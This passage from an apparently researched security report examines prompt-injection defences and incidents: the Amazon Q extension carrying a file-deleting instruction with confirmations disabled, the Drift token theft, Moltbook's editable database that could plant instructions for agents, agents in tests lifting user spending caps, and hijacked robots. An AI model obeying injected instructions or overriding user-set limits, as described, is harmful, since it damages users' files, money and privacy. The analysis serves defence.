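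Testing a defence against variations of known attacks is useful, but a filter that stops every attack in the test could still fail against someone who studies it and designs a new attack. Baek and colleagues identify the limited testing of defences against such adaptive attackers as a weakness in the research they reviewed.

Trusted and untrusted text can also be hard to tell apart. The buttons Microsoft found put their request into the user's own input box, so an assistant would have reason to treat it as coming from the user. Products often mix the two kinds of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents and found that all of them gave the model trusted and untrusted material in one shared context.

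Limiting permissions can help even when the model is fooled. If Gemini has no access to the windows, an attacker cannot use an invitation to make it open them. Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off every connection they do not need, but they do not rely on this in their revised ratings because most users are not security experts. Users who switch off a connection also lose it for their own requests.

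Some banks are imposing such limits themselves. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting automated access to accounts. Many institutions allow certain AI tools only limited, read-only access, so a tool can analyse a customer's spending but cannot pay a bill. Read-only access protects money better than privacy, because a tool that can also send messages or open links could still leak the account history.

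A limit is also much weaker if the agent can change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending cap. It would be safer if the bank or payment service enforced a cap that the agent cannot change, but users would then have to raise the cap personally to make an unexpectedly large payment.

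Confirmation leaves the final decision to the user. If Gemini had asked whether to turn on the boiler after a question about meetings, most people would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Google now asks users to approve potentially risky operations involving office data, several apps or a device. The main drawback is interruption. A person who has to approve many harmless actions each day may start accepting them without reading, and would then approve the attacker's request too.

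Nassi and colleagues suggest a more selective test. The assistant would work out what to do both with and without the outside text, and ask for confirmation only if the two results differed. This should catch an invitation that gets the assistant to turn on a boiler. But it would require extra computation and flag many legitimate requests. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the school's email requires, the result will depend on the email.

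They also propose asking the user before an agent uses a second tool for the same request. This would make it harder for an attacker to chain several actions, but it would also interrupt common requests, such as finding a free hour in the calendar and then booking it.

Securing a personal assistant often takes skill and makes it less convenient. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections in the four agents failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and that running these agents securely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. They also describe agents designed with security as a priority. These usually have fewer features and tighter restrictions, so people who want one assistant for everything may not choose them.

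### Whether the damage can be limited

David C sees no complete fix for injection, because the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. Google largely agrees. Gavish writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

Willison goes further and calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. This is convincing for attackers who can try repeatedly or target many people. Nassi and colleagues note that sending an invitation to more victims takes almost no extra effort, and a 1% success rate across a million users would still mean 10,000 takeovers. But Willison's judgement is too harsh for the crude injections that Google found on the web, which were mostly pranks or experiments. A good filter might stop nearly all of them.

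Pirch and colleagues propose borrowing defences from operating systems, which have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. An operating system restricts which files a program can open, whether or not the program is trustworthy. They compare the language model to an untrusted user whose permissions are controlled by the runtime. They argue that established techniques of this kind can mitigate many weaknesses in agents, even if attackers can still fool the model.

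In the Grok theft, a fixed limit on transfers, enforced by software that neither Grok nor Bankrbot could change, would have capped the loss however the attacker had worded the message. Such limits are more promising than relying on detection alone because they do not depend on anticipating every message.

It depends on the surrounding software, which has flaws of its own. OpenAI had isolated the spaces in which ChatGPT ran code for different accounts, but Check Point found that these spaces could exchange data through a shared internal service. The agents also need better separation between their parts. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the component that processed incoming text.

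Some useful tasks are hard to do under a strict limit. Pirch and colleagues call certain capabilities "insecure by design". For example, an agent that uses the user's files to answer a stranger's email has to read untrusted text, consult private information and send a message. A provider can ask the user to check the message before the agent sends it, but then the user has to do part of the work.

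Limits on payments and devices also do little to protect users from bad advice, because a user who follows a planted recommendation makes the purchase themselves. Nassi and colleagues propose preventing an assistant from saving memories after it uses a tool that brings in outside data. That would block many attempts to plant a recommendation, but it might miss the marketing buttons, whose request to save a memory arrives before the assistant reads the page.

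## Takeovers through a supplier: Amazon Q, Drift and Moltbook

Users can switch off connections they don't need and check what an assistant has stored about them, but they still have to trust the companies that build and run it. A weakness at one of those companies can expose all its customers at once, including careful ones. Between July 2025 and February 2026, outsiders got into the systems behind a coding assistant, a sales chatbot and a social network for AI agents. Only the chatbot case led to confirmed harm on a large scale.

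### A destructive instruction in an official update

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Programmers can install it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a code editor. In July 2025, an outsider inserted code into the extension that would start the assistant on the user's computer and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS released this code in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

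The added code would also have let the assistant use all its tools without asking the user, according to *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* by Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents. Confirmation requests, which Google now uses against prompt injection, would therefore have given no protection. An attacker who can edit the program around a model can also switch off the safeguards in that program.

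SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension's download page showed more than 964,000 installs. That is the total since the extension first appeared, and there is no public count of the people who received version 1.84.0. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) says nearly a million users were exposed, so its figure is probably too high.

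Press reports give different dates, but public records from GitHub, where AWS keeps the extension's code, resolve most of the differences. The times below are in UTC and come from Zenity's reconstruction and the dates on AWS's notice.

| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 to 20:30 | The outsider adds the instruction and the code that will load it |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
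| 18 July, 23:21 | Developers take the malicious code out of the source |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes the first press report |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its security notice (still 23 July in Seattle) |

The malicious code was in the extension's source for a little over five days, but in the newest release for only about 31 hours. Anyone who had installed version 1.84.0 and did not update was exposed for longer.

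Two other reported dates are less reliable. The alleged intruder claimed to have made a first approach at the end of June, but Zenity found no activity that month by the account in question, though the person may have used a different one. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates AWS's notice to 19 July, the day of the fix, but AWS's own page and SC Media both give 23 July as the publication date.

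AWS has not said when it discovered the intrusion, but it must have known by late on 18 July, about 27 hours after the release, because its developers were removing the code by then. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had told the company about a weakness in CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically turns source code into finished software. While looking into their report, AWS (2025) found that somebody had already used the weakness to steal a token for the extension's code. The company admits in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the token gave more access than it should have. Anyone who held it could change the code that AWS would later release.

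AWS notified users late, publishing its notice nearly five days after the clean release and 11 hours after the first press report. In an early version quoted by SC Media, AWS said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". By 25 July, it acknowledged that malicious code had gone out with the extension. The alleged intruder claimed to be testing whether Amazon would admit to poor security, and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, judged that AWS had failed that test. This judgement is fair, since people with version 1.84.0 needed to know that they should remove it.

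### Why the deletion failed

AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error. The alleged intruder told 404 Media that the program was "designed to be defective" and would serve as a warning. Both accounts can be true, because the syntax error could have been deliberate.

The intruder's motive is harder to establish. Someone who has broken into Amazon's software has good reason to claim afterwards that they meant no harm. But Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told The Stack that the intruder had worked carefully, acting on a Sunday and disguising one change as a colleague's routine edit. Someone that careful seems less likely to have overlooked an error in the most important part. Skilled programmers do make such mistakes, though, especially in code they cannot easily test.

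Accounts also differ on how far the code got. AWS says it was "unsuccessful in executing". The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that the faulty prompt was visibly running on customers' machines, and *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, also reports that the code ran there before failing because of a typo. Most likely, the added code started on some computers but failed before the assistant could act on the instruction.

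Corey Quinn, a specialist in AWS, argued in The Stack that Amazon could not know that nobody had suffered losses. Under the instruction, the assistant would record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, where AWS couldn't see it. His objection would be decisive if AWS had relied on reports from users' machines. But AWS relied on an inspection of the code, which can show that a program is unable to work even if nobody checks the computers where it was installed. No user has publicly reported deleted files.

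Under the three grades of evidence, the harm to Amazon Q's users ranks only as possible. The incident was still more serious than an unused weakness, because an attacker had used this one and reached real computers. The OECD entry credits "safeguards" with preventing the damage, but no source describes an AWS safeguard that did so. The only known obstacle was an error in the attacker's code. Without that error, the same release would have delivered a working version of the code to the same people.

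The near miss is weaker evidence of how much damage would have followed. The model might have refused such an obviously destructive instruction, and some users would have had backups or little access to cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* described the actual risk from this code as low. But a less conspicuous attacker would not have had to rely on the assistant. Bargury pointed out that the same access could have been used to install a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used the affected tools.

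The Amazon Q case also led Wiz to examine CodeBuild, where it found a related mistake in the settings. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the mistake could have given an outsider administrative control over four more AWS code repositories. One held a toolkit that JavaScript programmers use to connect their applications to AWS. According to The Hacker News (2026), Wiz reported the mistake on 25 August 2025 and AWS fixed it in September. Wiz claims that it put every AWS account at risk. This is best read as a worst case, because Wiz sells protection against this kind of problem and did not carry out such an attack.

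### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find potential customers. Its supplier, Salesloft, connected it to other services those companies used, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies store their customer records. Drift held a token for each connection. In August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy customer records from Salesforce.

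*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports an investigation for Google and its security firm Mandiant, dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders took information about business accounts, sales opportunities, user profiles and support cases. They then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, and the investigators believe that finding these was the intruders' main purpose. On 9 August the intruders also read email in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts that were connected to Drift.

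The break-in at the supplier had started much earlier. Mandiant's closing summary, in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Between March and June, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and obtained the tokens there. Nobody at Salesloft is known to have noticed anything before August. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* notes that the company had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's summary does not explain it either.

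Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), though some of them may have had a connection to Drift without losing any data. The number of people whose details the intruders copied is unknown and could be much larger, since a single company's support records may cover thousands of customers. According to a Google Cloud spokesperson cited in *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025), the exposure of personal information depended on how each company had used Drift and what it had stored.

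Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has published the most detailed account by an affected company. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. According to Cloudflare (2025), an intruder first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several days learning how they were organised. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

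Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or tokens into their requests for help, although Cloudflare did not ask for them. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them, but replaced them all. Customers who had asked for help might never have used the chatbot, and most would have had no reason to know that Salesloft existed. Their messages were exposed because a sales tool could read the same records as the support staff.

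The loss of privacy in this case is a realised harm, since intruders copied the data. Further attacks using the stolen passwords and keys are a possible harm. Cloudflare expects the intruders to use what they took against customers of the affected companies, but it reports no example. The intruders are unidentified. People on a Telegram channel claimed responsibility, but Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that they seemed to know only what was already public.

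### Why the chatbot looked normal

The intruders used Drift's tokens to read customer records directly, and none of the investigators describes any change to the chatbot's answers. A visitor on 17 August, while this was happening, would have been talking to the same chatbot as a month earlier. Reading every conversation and testing the model hourly for odd answers would not have revealed the attack. Filters for injected text and training against manipulation would not have helped either, because the attack never passed through the model.

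Access logs contained evidence of the intrusion. Salesloft publishes the network addresses that Drift's genuine traffic comes from, and it told customers to treat any other source as suspect. The intruders had connected from other addresses, including through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They also deleted the records of some of their searches, but Larsen and colleagues found that the underlying logs had survived, and Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from what remained.

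Few companies were checking for such attacks. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, argues that they often go undetected because the intruder stays within the access that the account already has. An export of customer records by a sales tool might look routine. Cloudflare began its response only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August, six days after the main theft.

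Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, avoided the theft because it had configured its Salesforce account to accept the token only from approved IP addresses. The security company Trend Micro reports that the intruders tried a stolen token on Okta's records and that this restriction stopped them. It worked without anyone having to notice the attack. The restriction might not have been enough if the intruders had sent their requests through Drift's own servers. They had been inside Drift's cloud systems, so they could perhaps have done this, but there is no sign that they did.

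Other companies lost less data because they had connected the chatbot to fewer of their systems. Sophos (2025) used it without linking it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Without that link, staff have to move sales enquiries into the customer records some other way, and saving them that work is one of the main reasons to buy such a tool. A connection that could add new enquiries but not read old support cases would have kept most of the benefit, if Salesforce and Drift could be set up to allow it.

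### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment while people watch, went viral in late January 2026. Many of its members run on OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker put on thousands of computers. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he wrote none of the site's code himself and left it to AI.

On 31 January, researchers at Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's entire database without logging in. The exposed data included about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

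The 1.5 million tokens belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no limit on registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could have registered a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). The number of people at risk was therefore close to 17,000, plus others who had left an email address to hear about a future product.

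404 Media reported that the fault would let anyone take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. An intruder could have posted whatever they wanted, but a Moltbook token gave control only of an agent's Moltbook account. It did not give access to the owner's email or computer, and the agent itself would have kept running as before. An intruder could have damaged an owner's reputation by posting under the agent's name, much as the Instagram intruders did with the accounts they seized.

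Some owners faced a larger risk because their agents had shared keys to other services, including OpenAI, in private messages. Anyone who copied such a key could have used the owner's account with that service and perhaps run up charges.

The ability to change posts was more dangerous than the ability to read them. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, and an intruder could have hidden instructions in a popular post. Agents with access to their owners' files or email might then have acted on those instructions. The fault in the website's database could therefore have let an intruder take over agents running on computers around the world without using any stolen tokens. Wiz did not test how many agents would have followed the instructions, and the number is unknown.

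Moltbook's first fix did not remove this danger. The site closed the tables that held tokens and owners' details at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, 83 minutes after Wiz reported the fault. An hour later, Wiz found that it could still edit public posts, and it changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked editing at 00:44 on 1 February, 75 minutes after the first fix. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00.

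No large-scale abuse of the database has come to light, but it could have gone unnoticed. Neither Wiz nor Moltbook has said when the fault began, and impersonation would have been hard to spot. People could already post on Moltbook while pretending to be agents, and some of its strangest posts were apparently fakes. An owner who saw an odd message from their own agent might have blamed the agent. Wiz notes that the fault casts doubt on all the posts and votes from the period. Wiz also showed that a stranger could rewrite a post, but harm to users remains only a possibility.

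### Who could detect the takeovers

In all three cases, the people at risk would have struggled to notice a takeover. Amazon Q's users could have read the extension's public code, but hardly anyone inspects an official Amazon update before installing it. Customers of the companies that used Drift could not see those companies' access logs. Moltbook's owners could see their agents' posts but not who else had a copy of their tokens.

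Outside researchers found the weaknesses in the Amazon Q and Moltbook cases by examining the supplier's systems rather than the AI's behaviour. Salesloft reported that it detected the Drift problem on its own, but only after the thefts had gone on for more than a week.

| Case | What the supplier could fix | What remained for others |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Cancel the stolen token, remove the code and release a clean version | Users had to install the new version, and makers of modified copies had to correct theirs |
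| Drift | Cancel the tokens it managed and secure its own systems | Client companies had to replace other keys, search the stolen records and warn their customers |
| Moltbook | Close the database and replace the exposed tokens | Owners had to replace any outside keys their agents had shared |

A break-in at a supplier can affect all its customers, but the supplier can also fix the problem for all of them at once. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 so that nobody else could install it. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every token that linked Drift to Salesforce, which cut off hundreds of stolen connections. If each company had run its own chatbot, an intruder would have had to break into each one separately, but each company would also have had to find and repair the damage alone.

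A supplier cannot fix the problem for every customer by itself when it does not hold the credentials. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel those keys and had to ask the customers to do it. Amazon Q users also had to act themselves, because the malicious code, although it could not run, stayed on their computers until they updated.

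### What recovery took

Moltbook closed its database within three hours of Wiz's report because one small team controlled everything that needed changing. Even with the database closed, copied tokens would have kept working until the site issued new ones, and a stolen OpenAI key would have kept working until its owner cancelled it.

Recovery from the Drift theft took weeks, and the supplier's warnings slowed it down. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security notes, did not tell them about the stolen tokens. Salesloft also said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google's investigators corrected this on 28 August, advising every customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Companies that had relied on Salesloft's statement may have lost eight days in which to replace their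 other keys.

Elastic, a software company, received no notification that it was affected, but it investigated after the public reports. It found that its Salesforce records were safe and that one email account had been exposed through Drift, which a company waiting to be notified might never have discovered.

Each company in the chain also added a delay. Cloudflare heard from its suppliers on 23 August and told its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the intruder copied their messages. It spent part of that time working out what was in the stolen text, which made its warning more useful. But it could have sent a general warning earlier and followed it with details, which would have let customers replace their passwords sooner.

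Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, removed all Salesloft software, and gave each service new credentials before reconnecting it. It now replaces those credentials every week, which limits how long a stolen one remains useful. But the main theft from Cloudflare came five days after the first login, so a weekly schedule might have been too slow. Weekly replacement would also have done little against intruders who were still inside Drift's systems and could collect the new tokens as they arrived.

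Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections to other services still missing. The precautions also affected people who had lost no data. Salesforce had cut its links with Salesloft's main sales product, where Mandiant found no sign of a compromise. Users lost access to their sales forecasts until the companies restored the connection in early September. In March 2026, Salesloft, which had by then combined with Clari, announced that it would gradually retire Drift in favour of a partner's product. It presented this as a business decision and did not blame the theft, although an analyst had told CyberScoop the previous September that the product's name was "totally tainted".

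Cloudflare accepted responsibility for choosing the tool and apologised to its customers, who had no part in that choice. The apology does not settle who should bear the losses, which is partly a legal question.

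## Robots taken over in people's homes

Over about a week in May 2024, strangers took over Deebot X2 robot vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in three homes in Minnesota, California and Texas. The intruders made sure that the owners noticed, whereas the people whose records leaked through Drift had nothing to see or hear while it happened. ABC News in Australia collected the owners' accounts, which Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* relays.

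### Three homes in one week

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his Ecovacs robot vacuum began to make a noise like a broken-up radio signal. He opened the app and saw that a stranger was using the robot's live camera and remote control. He took this for a glitch, changed his password and restarted the robot. It soon started moving again, and a voice shouted racial slurs through its speaker in front of his family. Swenson switched it off and moved it to the garage.

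On the same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through it. Five days later, according to PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family*, a robot in El Paso began shouting slurs at its owners in the middle of the night, and they unplugged it.

The takeovers harmed the owners' privacy and peace of mind. None of the accounts mentions an injury to a person or the dog.

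Swenson thought the intrusion could have been worse. His robot was kept on the same floor as the main bedroom, where his youngest children took showers, and a silent intruder could have kept watching. In all three known cases, the intruders wanted attention. Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* notes that the total number of affected vacuums is unknown. Owners whose intruders only watched would have had little reason to report anything.

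### Reused passwords and an unchecked PIN

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries email addresses and passwords stolen from other services, hoping that people have reused them. The company investigated at the end of May 2024 and found that log-in attempts had reached 90 times the daily average, all from one internet address, which it blocked. Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities* quotes a company statement saying it found no evidence that anyone had obtained passwords by breaching its systems. Global News reported this as a finding that no owner's account had been hacked, which is more than the company claimed.

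Owners had to enter a four-digit PIN as well as a password before they could watch the video or drive the robot. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) explains that only the app checked the PIN, and neither the robot nor Ecovacs' servers confirmed the result. Someone with enough skill could therefore get past the PIN. Two security researchers had shown this publicly in 2023, months before the attacks.

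The company's explanation and the researchers' warning are compatible. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52327* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the PIN flaw as one that an attacker could use after logging in. An intruder therefore needed both access to an account, which a reused password could provide, and a way past the PIN. The intruders most likely used a reused password and the PIN flaw together, but this is unconfirmed. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* notes that nobody knows whether Swenson had reused his password.

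The password theory does not easily explain how the intruder came back after Swenson had changed his password. Ecovacs' system may have let an open session continue after the change, but the company has not said so.

The researchers had also found a way to take over Ecovacs robots through Bluetooth, the short-range radio link. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* reports that ABC tested it with help from one of them, Dennis Giese, on a vacuum whose owner had agreed. Using a smartphone more than 100 metres away, the reporters gained access to the camera and microphone. This is demonstrated harm, but the Bluetooth method probably does not explain the attacks in May, because the intruders would have had to get close to homes in three distant states within a few days.

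Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* suggests that a conference talk by Giese and his colleague Braelynn Luedtke inspired the attacks. This can't be right, because they gave the talk in August 2024, three months after the attacks.

Ecovacs handled the victims' questions poorly. Swenson contacted the company several times and asked whether the same thing had happened to anyone else. A representative told him about credential stuffing, but he says nobody told him about the problem with the PIN. The company said it had promptly emailed customers telling them to change their passwords. The advice was sensible, but owners who followed it had no way of knowing that the PIN, which was also supposed to protect their cameras, did not work.

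### A year of repairs

The researchers had warned Ecovacs about a range of flaws in December 2023. In August 2024, after their talk, the company told TechCrunch that users did "not need to worry excessively", because such attacks were very rare and needed specialised tools. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) reports that Ecovacs soon changed its position and promised fixes. ABC's later test with an ordinary phone weakens the claim about specialised tools, although the reporters had an expert's help.

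By October, Ecovacs was calling the PIN problem "resolved", but one of the researchers who had disclosed it said the fix was insufficient. The company's later actions support the researcher. On 17 December 2024, Ecovacs acknowledged the flaw in its *Security Advisory* (2024) on the live video feed and announced a repair that included a change to its servers, about seven months after the attacks and a year after the researchers' warning.

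Checking the PIN on the servers protected every robot at once, but the Bluetooth flaw was in the robots themselves, so each one had to install new software. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (November 2024) on Bluetooth listed eight models, each with its own corrected software version, and reported that the company had sent the update to all users. A robot that is switched off would not receive the update and would still be vulnerable if somebody later turned it back on.

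Other flaws took longer to fix. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), published in January 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed at least one flaw, in unspecified models, with no fix available. The same researchers then found problems in the vacuums and their base stations, for which Ecovacs has released updates, according to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*. In November 2025, Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2025) announced a fix for a weak administrator password and a poorly closed serial port in the X2 Omni. The flaw's identification number dates from 2024. It was probably less urgent than the PIN flaw, since an attacker would normally have to handle the robot to connect to its serial port.

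People can keep a robot vacuum for years and have little reason to think about its software while it still cleans the floor. Kaspersky recommends installing every update and putting the robot on a guest network, which makes it harder for an intruder to go on to attack the household's phones and computers. Neither step would have stopped the attacks in May, because Ecovacs had not yet fixed the PIN check and a guest network does not prevent someone from using a robot's camera through the manufacturer's servers.

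### Thousands of Romo vacuums

In February 2026, a flaw came to light in the servers of DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, found it by accident when he wanted to drive his new Romo, DJI's first robot vacuum, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and obtained the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

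Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Azdoufal could access live video, sound from the microphones and maps of the rooms. DroneDJ (2026) adds that the servers reportedly exposed the homes' IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where the homes are. Someone with all of this could learn a home's layout, when it was empty and approximately where to find it. These reports give details of watching, listening and mapping. They do not show that Azdoufal drove anyone else's robot, although headlines say he gained "control" of the vacuums.

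TechSpot gives a higher count, of more than 10,000 DJI devices. That count may include DJI's portable power stations, some of which had the same flaw. A power station would not have exposed video of someone's living room, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how many homes had their privacy at risk.

The flaw resembles the one in Instagram's recovery tool. DJI's servers received a genuine token but did not properly check which machines it covered, just as Meta's system sent a reset link without checking whose address it was using. Neither the vacuum owners nor the Instagram users had made a mistake that gave the intruder access.

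DJI and Azdoufal give different accounts of how the company learned of the problem. Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had already found the flaw in late January during a routine internal review, and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. The accounts may both be true, in which case DJI knew about the flaw while the servers were still open to outsiders. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* dates the start of a two-stage repair to 8 February, one to three weeks after DJI says it found the flaw.

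DJI's fix came much faster than Ecovacs' repair of its PIN check and required nothing from owners, but it was less complete than DJI first suggested. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the company was still working on the flaws when the story broke. According to TechSpot, Azdoufal found other weaknesses, including one so serious that The Verge withheld the details. DJI later wrote that it had fully resolved the flaw found in its January review, but its statement does not mention the others.

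DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused owners' data. It attributes the activity it saw "primarily" to security researchers, so others may have been responsible for some of it. Azdoufal says he did not exploit his access. Harm to Romo owners is therefore possible but unconfirmed, and they would have had difficulty noticing if someone had been watching.

DJI also points out that the Romo holds three security certifications, including one for European requirements on connected products. The company does not say whether the testers examined the part of its servers that failed, so the certifications are weak evidence about this kind of flaw. The company now plans to submit the robot and its app to independent audits.

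TechSpot also raises the concern that a manufacturer's employees may be able to see into customers' homes if they have the right credentials. Fixing the servers so that one owner cannot reach another's robot would not remove this risk. The manufacturer would also have to limit what its staff can access and log who accesses it.

### Physical force

A hijacked vacuum can frighten a pet or get under someone's feet, but it is too small and weak to do much damage. Some of the same flaws affected Ecovacs' lawnmowers, which have blades. CISA warned that an attacker within Bluetooth range could in some cases take complete control of an Ecovacs robot by combining several flaws. The researchers could reach the mowers from more than 100 metres away, about twice the distance they gave for vacuums. There are no known attacks on the mowers, and a robot's built-in safety sensors might limit what an intruder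 could do, unless an intruder with complete control could also switch them off.

The Chinese company Unitree makes stronger robots, including four-legged and humanoid models. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth setup of several models, including the G1 humanoid, that could let someone nearby take full control of a robot. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to users. More flaws in the G1 became public in August 2026. Neither set of flaws is known to have been used in an attack on an owner's robot, so the harm is still only potential.

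At GEEKCon, a security contest held in Shanghai in December 2025, a research group called DARKNAVY hijacked a Unitree humanoid robot and made it strike a mannequin. This is demonstrated harm, since it shows that an intruder can make a robot hit someone, but it does not show how badly the blow would have hurt a person. An alert adult might have stepped out of reach, but a small child or someone asleep could not have.

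Few households own a humanoid robot yet. Lichtenberg writes that Tesla, Figure and 1X are racing to build household humanoids that can do chores. He also quotes Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum and thinks today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous. If Brooks is right, families may be slower to buy them, which would limit the number of people at risk. But even a clumsy robot can knock someone over if it is heavy.

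None of the takeovers of Ecovacs, DJI or Unitree robots is known to have injured anyone. For people at home, the only documented harm so far is the intrusion itself. Unlike the windows and boiler in the Gemini experiments, a robot vacuum can move around the home, so an intruder can drive one with a camera from the hall into a bedroom while the owner may assume that it is cleaning.

### Spread between nearby machines

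According to Kaspersky, an attacker who had broken into one Ecovacs robot could also use it to attack others within Bluetooth range, because the company used the same encryption key for all its devices. Kaspersky suggests that a self-spreading program could infect robots "anywhere in the world". That is speculative, because a program spreading by Bluetooth would need another route, such as the internet, to reach vulnerable robots that were out of range of any infected one.

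The evidence for Unitree's robots is stronger. Makris and Finisterre warned that a compromised robot could attack others nearby, and in Shanghai the researchers used the first humanoid to take over a second one, which was reportedly offline. Disconnecting a robot from the internet may therefore not protect it if its short-range radio stays on.

The better demonstration of infection spreading between robots involved only two humanoids at a contest. A chain of infections needs many vulnerable machines close together, and humanoids are more likely to be close together in a warehouse, laboratory or showroom than in neighbouring homes. An apartment building may contain dozens of robot vacuums within range of each other, though from several manufacturers. For households, spread between vacuums is therefore the more realistic concern at present.

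Spread from robot to robot would also complicate recovery. Ecovacs could block one internet address to stop the log-in attempts it had seen, but it could not block a signal passing between two flats. If an owner removed the malware from one robot while an infected one was still running next door, the first could be infected again. The manufacturer would have to get the update onto nearly all the vulnerable robots in the area, including those whose owners no longer paid attention to them.

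### How much of this was AI

An OECD database of AI incidents includes the Ecovacs attacks. Its entry, *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), lists them because of the vacuum's autonomous navigation and voice output. The vacuum does use AI to navigate, but an intruder driving it remotely overrode that navigation. The intruders used the vacuum's camera, remote control and speaker, none of which needs AI. Swenson thought the voice in his home sounded like a teenager's, so it probably came from a person rather than the robot's own software.

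| Case | What the intruder or tester could use | Part AI played in gaining access | Grade of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs attacks, May 2024 | Camera, speaker and remote control | None known | Realised |
| ABC's Ecovacs test | Camera and microphone | None known | Demonstrated |
| DJI Romo, February 2026 | Video, sound and floor plans | A coding assistant helped the finder | Possible |
| Unitree flaws, September 2025 | Full control of the robot | None needed | Possible |
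| Shanghai demonstration | Movement, and a route to a second robot | The robot's own AI agent was reportedly the way in | Demonstrated |

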